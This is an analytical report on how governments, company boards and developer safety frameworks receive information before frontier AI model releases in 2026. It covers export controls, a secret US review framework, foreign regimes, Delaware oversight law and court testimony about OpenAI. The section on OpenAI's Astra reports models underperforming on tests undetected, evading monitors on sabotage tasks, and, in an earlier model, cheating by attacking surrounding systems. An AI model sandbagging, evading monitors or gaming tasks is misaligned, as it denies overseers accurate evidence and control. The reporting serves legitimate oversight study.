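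Acting quickly also has some merit. Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls or rents, so it could restore them once the parties had established the facts. If the officials had waited for better evidence and their fears had been correct, nobody could have undone the attacks that took place in the meantime.

The legal basis is more doubtful. The letter cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the military intelligence ground some factual support, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, and Congress was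 considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Secrecy made the order hard to obey as well as hard to challenge. The letter did not specify the security concern, and on 12 June Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Developers can't fix a weakness without knowing what it is, so a review meant to get problems fixed requires officials to share information with developers as well as receive it.

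Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department often sends chip exporters confidential letters of this kind, usually about particular customers in China. Those letters rarely affect the public. This one withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, and the public could not read the letter.

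Outsiders also had reason to want to see the grounds for the export controls, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published reasons, it is hard to distinguish a safety decision from a reprisal. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

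### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June. The day before, two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

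OpenAI complied. It said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government and shared the names of the partners taking part. About 20 organisations got the model at first (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users that the limited launch was "bad news" and that the company was working to release the model generally as soon as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

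Before the public release, OpenAI gave the government a launch plan, an account of what the models could do, and a list of users. It also delayed the release by at least 12 days at the government's request, without an export-control letter or any other formal order. OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the press reports explain what changed between 26 June and 8 July. Officials may have run tests and found nothing alarming, or the partners may have used the time to fix weaknesses in their own software. The first explanation would suggest that future developers should give testers more time before launch. The second would mean that they need a staged release even if the tests go well.

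### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August. On 4 August it went over the framework with selected companies and told them it would not publish the document. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework is not meant to restrict open models after their release, although a developer can't recall published weights if a problem emerges. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part in a review.

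Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. That avoids testing an early snapshot whose abilities may change, but it leaves less time for testing. If the developer in the example finishes its safeguards on day 33, a government tester who waits for them has a week before partners get the model. It might be better to give officials an early version on day 10 to look for dangerous abilities, then the finished safeguards on day 33.

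During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access, though Axios does not say whose employees. If the limit applies to government employees, it protects the developer's secrets. If it applies to the developer's own employees, it would be the first American rule to restrict internal deployment, and the developer in the example might have to scale back internal use five days after it began.

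#### The lawsuit over the text

On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, and sued on 1 September. The group's main complaint is that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

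The government's answer on 30 October was to withhold everything. But it had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
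| 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The messages show that officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework existed. The first message is from the day the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So developers now tell the federal government who will use a model first, which neither California nor the EU requires in this form. The list of records doesn't show what test results, if any, accompany the names.

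#### What secrecy means for a developer

The order makes the benchmark secret, with good reason. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments might learn from them which weaknesses in American networks worry the NSA. These reasons apply less strongly to the procedure, because publishing the length of the review, the office to contact and the form of access would help few attackers.

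A White House official defended the decision by telling Axios that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The threshold is classified, and developers and researchers receive it only "as appropriate".

A developer that officials did not brief has to guess whether its model is covered. It can ask, but it may not know whom to ask or what the answer will commit it to. If the developer in the example asks on day 35 and learns at once that its model is covered, it can offer the government five days of access or postpone the partner preview. If it asks on day 5, it gains 30 days but must let officials examine a model that may turn out not to be covered. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer for review because they know too little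 about it.

The largest developers have less trouble because they have seen the framework and already have staff who deal with the agencies. Stan (2026) makes this objection on behalf of smaller companies in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and a coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the framework to be published.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. Nothing suggests this has happened, but rivals and journalists currently have no list of trusted partners to check.

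### Britain's voluntary route

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, most of which are American, for access to models before release. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies and several governments agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release, but the agreement was not binding and did not specify how many days testers would have.

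In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released in March without promptly publishing full details of its safety tests. Google replied that the institute had tested the model, but it is unclear from that reply whether the testing took place before the launch. An agreement on early access should therefore at least record the dates of testing.

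By 2026 the institute had better access to some companies' models. Anthropic named it among the groups that attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. British testers therefore saw the model before its release, while the EU's cybersecurity agency could not test it until September.

A voluntary arrangement depends on the developer's government as well as the developer. The US request to withhold new models from the institute, since withdrawn, could have ended that access without any change in British policy. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether those partners could include foreign governments. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments as an unknown.

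If the developer in the example gave both governments access on day 10, British testers would have 30 days to test the model before any partner used it. If Britain counted as an ordinary trusted partner, it would get the model on day 40, at the same time as the companies it might want to warn.

### China and South Korea

China comes closer to requiring approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company files its assessment along with information about its training data, lists of blocked keywords and test questions, and waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching.

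Much of China's review concerns political control. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, for instance, a company should prepare a bank of questions that its service should refuse to answer, and the service should refuse at least 95% of them. An official may therefore receive a detailed file before a public release but learn little about whether the model can break into computer networks. The rules also exempt services not offered to the public, so in the example release they would apply to the public launch on day 70 but not to internal use on day 5.

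South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the American state laws more than the Chinese rules. Developers of the most powerful systems, those that meet the government's threshold of 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. They don't need the ministry's consent under the act to release a system. The government has promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

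### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government a firmer right to information. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require the broadest disclosure. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers to provide material on request, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Developers would be barred from deploying an advanced model without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day.

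Government testers who had a model's weights could run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards without relying on the developer to set up the tests. They would also have to protect the weights, since a thief who broke into the department could steal several companies' models at once. This risk is a strong reason to prefer supervised access on the developer's premises where that is enough for the test.

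Other proposals are narrower or less definite. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain systems before deployment but is mainly about discrimination. It also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which outlines transparency rules and security tests for frontier models. The Center for American Progress regards two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of the summer's problems. It wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and come with mandatory disclosure and court review.

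Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, so a developer might be able to choose an evaluator with little experience. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

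That standard would have protected Fable 5 from the letter of 12 June, which gave no specifics and relied on a report whose findings Anthropic says weaker models could match. It would also make early information much more valuable. To persuade a judge before day 70, officials in the example would have to test the model, compare it with others and write up the results while the developer was still preparing the launch.

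## What developers' policies and company law send to committees and boards

US federal law does not specify what a developer's directors must see before a launch, and state and European rules barely address this. Company law requires directors to stay informed about the risks that matter most to the business. Beyond that minimum, each developer's safety framework sets out who in the company reads the test results and who decides whether to launch.

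### The directors' duty to stay informed

Anthropic, OpenAI's main business and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations. Delaware's courts hold directors to a duty of oversight named after *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. If directors fail in either way, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. But they have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job and weren't just careless.

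*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that allegedly had no such system. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and a shareholder sued. Managers had received test results showing contamination well before the deaths, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court found no sign of a board committee for food safety, a regular time to discuss it, or a rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had given the board some favourable information and withheld unfavourable reports. Blue Bell pointed out that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this did not show the board itself was monitoring safety.

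The 2021 Boeing ruling followed two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner that killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. They also alleged that directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it, and that employees' safety complaints had no reliable route to the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim proceed on the allegations that directors had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and that, after the first crash, they had treated a clear warning as a publicity problem.

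Such claims rarely succeed. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. In Blue Bell and Boeing, the courts assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and decided only that the suits could continue. Blue Bell then settled for $60 million and Boeing for $237.5 million, so no court ruled on what the directors had done.

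In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board had made a committee responsible for cybersecurity, and shareholders alleged that the full board then went more than two years without discussing it. The judge thought this was poor oversight, but not bad faith. An AI developer's board could probably defeat most claims by making a committee responsible for model safety, even if it seldom reported back.

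#### How far the duty reaches an AI developer

These rulings could apply to AI developers by analogy. A company that sells little except access to its models depends on their safety about as much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream. Its own safety framework describes how those models could cause a catastrophe, so the directors could hardly argue that nobody had identified the risk. The analogy is weaker for Alphabet, because a court might treat its frontier models as one business among several.

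Delaware judges have been more willing to let claims proceed when a company broke the law than when its directors misjudged a business risk. Until recently, there were few AI laws. Now that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force, a board that has no way to learn whether the company obeys them is more exposed to such claims than it was in 2024. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a related duty to report serious warning signs in their own area to their superiors or the board.

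However, directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so a disaster matters in such a suit because it damages the business. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of the people the company affects, but only shareholders can enforce that obligation under Delaware law.

The duty also has no timetable. A board that discusses model safety once a quarter probably satisfies it, even if the entire example release falls between two meetings. A director has to rely on the company's own policy to learn about a particular launch in time.

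### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented danger and must have adequate safeguards during development.

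OpenAI staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or call for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or tests by outside evaluators.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report. This covers:

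- the ways the model could cause severe harm, and the safeguard against each
- how well the safeguards work
- the risk that remains
- notable limitations of the information in the report

The last item tells readers which tests were weak, so they can ask for better ones. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". If the group and the chief executive disagree, the release goes ahead unless the board steps in.

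OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but it has to know about the disagreement to step in. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", may review decisions, and can "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership as necessary". However, the framework doesn't oblige the chief executive to tell the committee that a launch is coming or that the advisory group objected to it. Employees may also request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, so an employee could learn of an objection before a director who hasn't asked.

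The framework requires the Capabilities Report before deployment but does not specify how long before. In the example release, the advisory group could receive it on day 39 and the partners could have the model the next day. The same procedure applies to an AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it, so the report would be due before day 5. This is earlier than the EU's Model Report, but the report goes to a committee that the chief executive's team appoints.

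OpenAI mentions the US government as a source of advice on risk, but the framework doesn't promise to notify it of a launch.

#### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the EU. It covers the Model Report, incident reports to authorities and the company's internal responsibilities. The two policies define severe risk differently. The older definition starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in line with California law. An advisory group that followed only the older policy could properly ignore a danger that the newer policy treats as severe.

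Manipulation is another difference. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, when it decided that the risk didn't meet the framework's criteria. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation among the main systemic risks, so the 2026 policy covers it again. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. That may be true of election propaganda, which depends heavily on how people use a model. But with this approach, an overseer may receive little evidence about manipulation before launch.

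The older policy doesn't depend on compute, so it can cover a dangerous model that falls below California's threshold, which is one clear advantage for overseers.

### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and has the authority to delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, doesn't mention this authority and gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

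The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan. OpenAI gave them a set of undertakings, and they did not oppose the plan.

Under the undertakings, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot be a director of the commercial company but may attend that company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, including on safety and security. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

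The chair therefore no longer has to know what to ask for when information has reached the company's board. But the undertakings entitle the chair only to what management has already given the directors. If the chief executive approved a launch without telling them, the chair might not hear of it either. The two boards also had almost the same members when the arrangement began, so most of the people overseeing the company for the Foundation were also the company's directors.

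The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, such as a change to the committee's powers. The undertakings don't require OpenAI to send them a file on each model, so they might not learn that the committee had allowed a risky model to be released.

### Astra: the first model at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest cybersecurity level. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level, which it had concluded the previous night after several days of tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The public learned of this finding 27 days before the release, although neither the framework nor SB 53 required an announcement that early. Goryachev, an AI governance blogger, notes that OpenAI also promised tests by government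 agencies and selected safety organisations before wider deployment, but had not named any agencies or set a timetable.

For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 18 August 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

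OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. The company concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

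People could disagree about whether this amounts to halting development. OpenAI could argue that it only suspected the model was Critical until the end of August, and that it had the safeguards in place by then. A critic could argue that some work on a suspected Critical model continued before OpenAI had finished the safeguards. To settle this, an overseer would need to know when the advisory group received each report and what it recommended. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI released with the model gives those dates or mentions the advisory group or the board's committee.

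Both documents do contain useful evidence. The overview does more than reassure readers, since it acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

*Path to Astra* also reports a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Testers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

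Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test related to Astra's training. It also expanded its discussion of the work's limits, noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove a model is reliable. Later that month, it corrected scores on a health test that had been run with the wrong settings. Companies should correct their documents, but a director who approved the release based on the launch-day version would have seen a perfect score without the full explanation.

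The card shows that the framework also affected internal use. Before staff could use Astra, OpenAI required it to pass tests of alignment, meaning its tendency to stay within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI also restricted access at first and paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. An internal reviewer therefore had evidence to examine before wide staff use began, a stage that neither California's public report nor Europe's launch-day deadline covers.

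### From test results to a decision at Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its main document for overseers is the Risk Report, which goes beyond test scores to explain how a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes the report with some details redacted, such as training methods, and aims to have independent outsiders review it.

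A Risk Report covers the company's models together, so it isn't tied to a particular launch. The first one, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is about 100 pages long, with one appendix fully redacted. In the example release, a report dated day −20 would contain little about a model still in training. Anthropic can publish an update on an individual model between reports, and it revised its rules for these updates in May.

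Information about a single model follows the internal route Anthropic described for Mythos Preview, which ends with the Responsible Scaling Officer's assessment. The public gets the system card at launch.

The role of Anthropic's board has grown. Under version 2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board and the company's trust, but neither body had a right to refuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the third version as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust a veto over big advances in capability. Smaller releases could still go ahead without the board's agreement, so how much the veto covers depends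 largely on who decides that an advance is big.

#### The promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. The third version dropped this commitment.

In its policy, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. The policy keeps some commitments that apply only if competitors make similar ones. A later revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that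 is appropriate.

Under the old policy, a director who learned that a model had passed a threshold without the required safeguards could point to a promise to stop. Under the new one, the director receives an argument that the benefits outweigh the risks and has to judge whether it is right, which takes more evidence and expertise. The fuller Risk Reports supply some of that evidence, but they come from the company that wants to proceed.

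### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the arrangements the company described in 2023, the trust elects a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, and the company must notify it of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

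In its first years, the trust's main power was over who sat on the board, which is a slow way to influence a launch. Its role became more direct on 29 April, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company must now give the trust "regular briefings". The trust may also request an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

The power over reviewers may be the most useful of the three. A company that picks its own reviewer can favour someone sympathetic, and the trustees have less reason to accept that because they own no shares. Requesting a review also gives them access to expertise they lack. But a review of a Risk Report that covers many models may come too late for a particular release. "Regular" briefings could also be anything from weekly to yearly, and the log entry doesn't include requirements for their content.

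### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Early-warning tests show when a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before the company releases the model externally.

The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with certain advanced research abilities. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. If these are lower than the critical levels, internal reviewers may hear about a worrying trend sooner.

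The framework has relied on councils of Google and Google DeepMind staff for its reviews and does not give Alphabet's board a role in individual releases. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This trigger is narrow because a company confident in its safeguards would consider the risk mitigated and have no reason to contact the authorities, even though a government might want to check that judgement.

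### The three routes compared

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do staff write? | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report if the model crosses a threshold | Internal assessment; system card; Risk Report on the company's models | Test results; safety case if the model reaches a critical level |
| Who receives it? | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer; the public gets the system card and a redacted Risk Report | Internal councils |
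| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designee | The Responsible Scaling Officer assesses the risk; top executives must agree to big advances, on thezvi's reading | An internal governance body |
| What can the board do? | Demand reports and reverse decisions; the Foundation's committee can halt a release | Block big advances, on thezvi's reading | No stated role in a release |
| What happens on disagreement? | The chief executive can overrule the advisory group | Any one of four parties can stop a big advance, on thezvi's reading | No stated procedure for outside appeal |
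| When does a government hear? | When the law requires it; no general promise of notice | Before broad release, for models that significantly advance national security abilities, under the summer 2026 commitments | If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

OpenAI's documented process is the easiest to follow, and it leaves the most to one person's discretion until the board or its committee acts. Directors are more likely to see the evidence if the board has a veto like the one thezvi describes at Anthropic, because executives then have to persuade the board.

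A framework could also set when new evidence is due. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that METR doesn't present as a recommendation, requires light tests each time a model's effective compute doubles, and before new teams get access, the model gets new tools, or it runs significant internal operations. In the example release, this would produce results during training and again just before day 5. A company could send these to its board with little extra work, since staff would already have them.

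### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large developers' frameworks, as they stood in 2025, contain less about who receives what.

Under its Frontier AI Framework, Meta would stop developing a model at the highest risk level and keep a model at the next level in-house until the company had reduced the risk. Senior managers make the decision after an internal review.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to name an employee responsible for each risk. Its Risk Management Framework sets some numerical limits, including a rate of dishonesty below one in two on a test of whether a model lies under pressure. An overseer can check a number more easily than a word like "adequate", but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

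Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, the executives in charge of the company's AI governance programme receive the results of capability tests from before and after safeguards are applied. They or their delegates decide whether to deploy the model. Comparing the results helps them judge how much the company relies on safeguards that someone might break.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework requires teams to test new frontier models for critical capabilities before launch, and senior leaders review the evidence on safeguards. Amazon has committed not to deploy a model if its safeguards aren't good enough.

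None of the four gave the board a defined role in individual releases. Directors can still demand information under ordinary company law, but they would have to know that it exists.

### What a written promise cannot prove

An overseer who reads a framework also needs to know which version applies. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Two of those five came out 27 days apart, less than half the duration of the example release. Some revisions gave overseers more, including the trust's new powers. But a company that can change its promises this quickly can also withdraw them, and thezvi concludes that the policy's central principle is trust.

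Anthropic argues that its policy should be flexible because evidence about AI changes fast. When it announced the third version, it said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Flexibility and accountability can be compatible, provided that overseers hear about a change before it affects a launch. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI promises to present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The policy doesn't specify that either must approve the updates, and OpenAI can explain them publicly up to 30 days later.

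A policy also can't show outsiders whether staff followed it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and counting the best. The delay was trivial, but the missing techniques could have made a model look weaker than it was. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal. It responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

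A policy also can't guarantee that the people who do the work will stay in place. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026, while the company was preparing Astra. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The framework assigns duties to the advisory group and the chief executive, but doesn't set how many people must prepare the reports they read. A director could receive every required document without noticing that half as many staff as before had worked on them.

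Vague wording makes a promise even harder to check. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but objects that it doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two honest reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the safeguards met that standard, and the chief executive's view would prevail.

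Some of the most detailed promises may also have little legal force. OpenAI risks a fine if it breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53, but that framework is its newer policy, not the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A breach of the Preparedness Framework might still count as a breach of OpenAI's newer policy, because the newer policy refers to it for details of how the company decides on releases. A court would have to settle that.

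OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In the example release, a reviewer would then have part of the paperwork before day 0, when stopping is easier and no staff depend on the model yet. OpenAI was still working on the rules that would bind it to do this.

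OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders check its practices. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover interviews with employees, disputes over findings and what the assessors may publish. The assessors could therefore discover that a safeguard doesn't work, but they might never learn what the board was told about it.

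## Reports from inside OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

AI companies usually don't disclose what their directors hear about a launch. OpenAI is the main exception, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. Former directors and executives testified under oath in the case. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reported that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026. A three-week trial followed that spring in Oakland, California.

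The evidence covers four occasions in 2022 and 2023 when someone who should have known about a release or its safety review was told nothing, or was told something that witnesses say was untrue. Most of the evidence comes from seven people, several of whom had a stake in the outcome or in how others judged their role.

| Witness | Position at the time | What might colour the evidence |
|---|---|---|
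| Helen Toner | Outside director | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Voted to dismiss Altman, then changed sides; still has a financial interest in OpenAI |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Supplied evidence against Altman, then backed his return; now runs a rival company |
| Shivon Zilis | Director until 2023 | Works for Musk's company Neuralink; mother of four of his children |
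| Rosie Campbell | Safety researcher | Left after OpenAI closed her team |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Defendant |

### The Deployment Safety Board

Three of the four events involve the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft set up to review AI systems before release. It was separate from the board of directors, although witnesses sometimes call both "the board".

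The committee's approval meant less than its name suggests. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). A director who heard that the committee had approved something knew it had been reviewed, but still needed to ask what the reviewers had looked at.

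### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner first said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as reported in Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She repeated this under oath two years later. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her as saying that she was used to the board not being informed.

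Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were directors who also ran the company. The complaint is that the outside directors didn't know about the launch. A rule that required the company to inform "a member of the board" would have been satisfied before anyone outside management heard about it.

Zilis, also a director then, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman's failure to tell the board was one reason the board dismissed him. Three former directors have given sworn evidence about the missing notice, and it is the best supported of the four events. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom.

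An executive might honestly have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to bring to the directors. Developers had been able to use the base model since March 2022, and people inside OpenAI thought of the launch as a low-key research preview. It looks like an obvious matter for a board in hindsight partly because ChatGPT became so popular.

But the launch did change who could use the technology. Anyone with an account could now type in a question, whereas previously developers had to build something with the model. A rule that required notice only of new models might not have applied to the launch, but one that also required notice of new groups of users would have. Executives could have followed that rule without guessing how popular the product would be.

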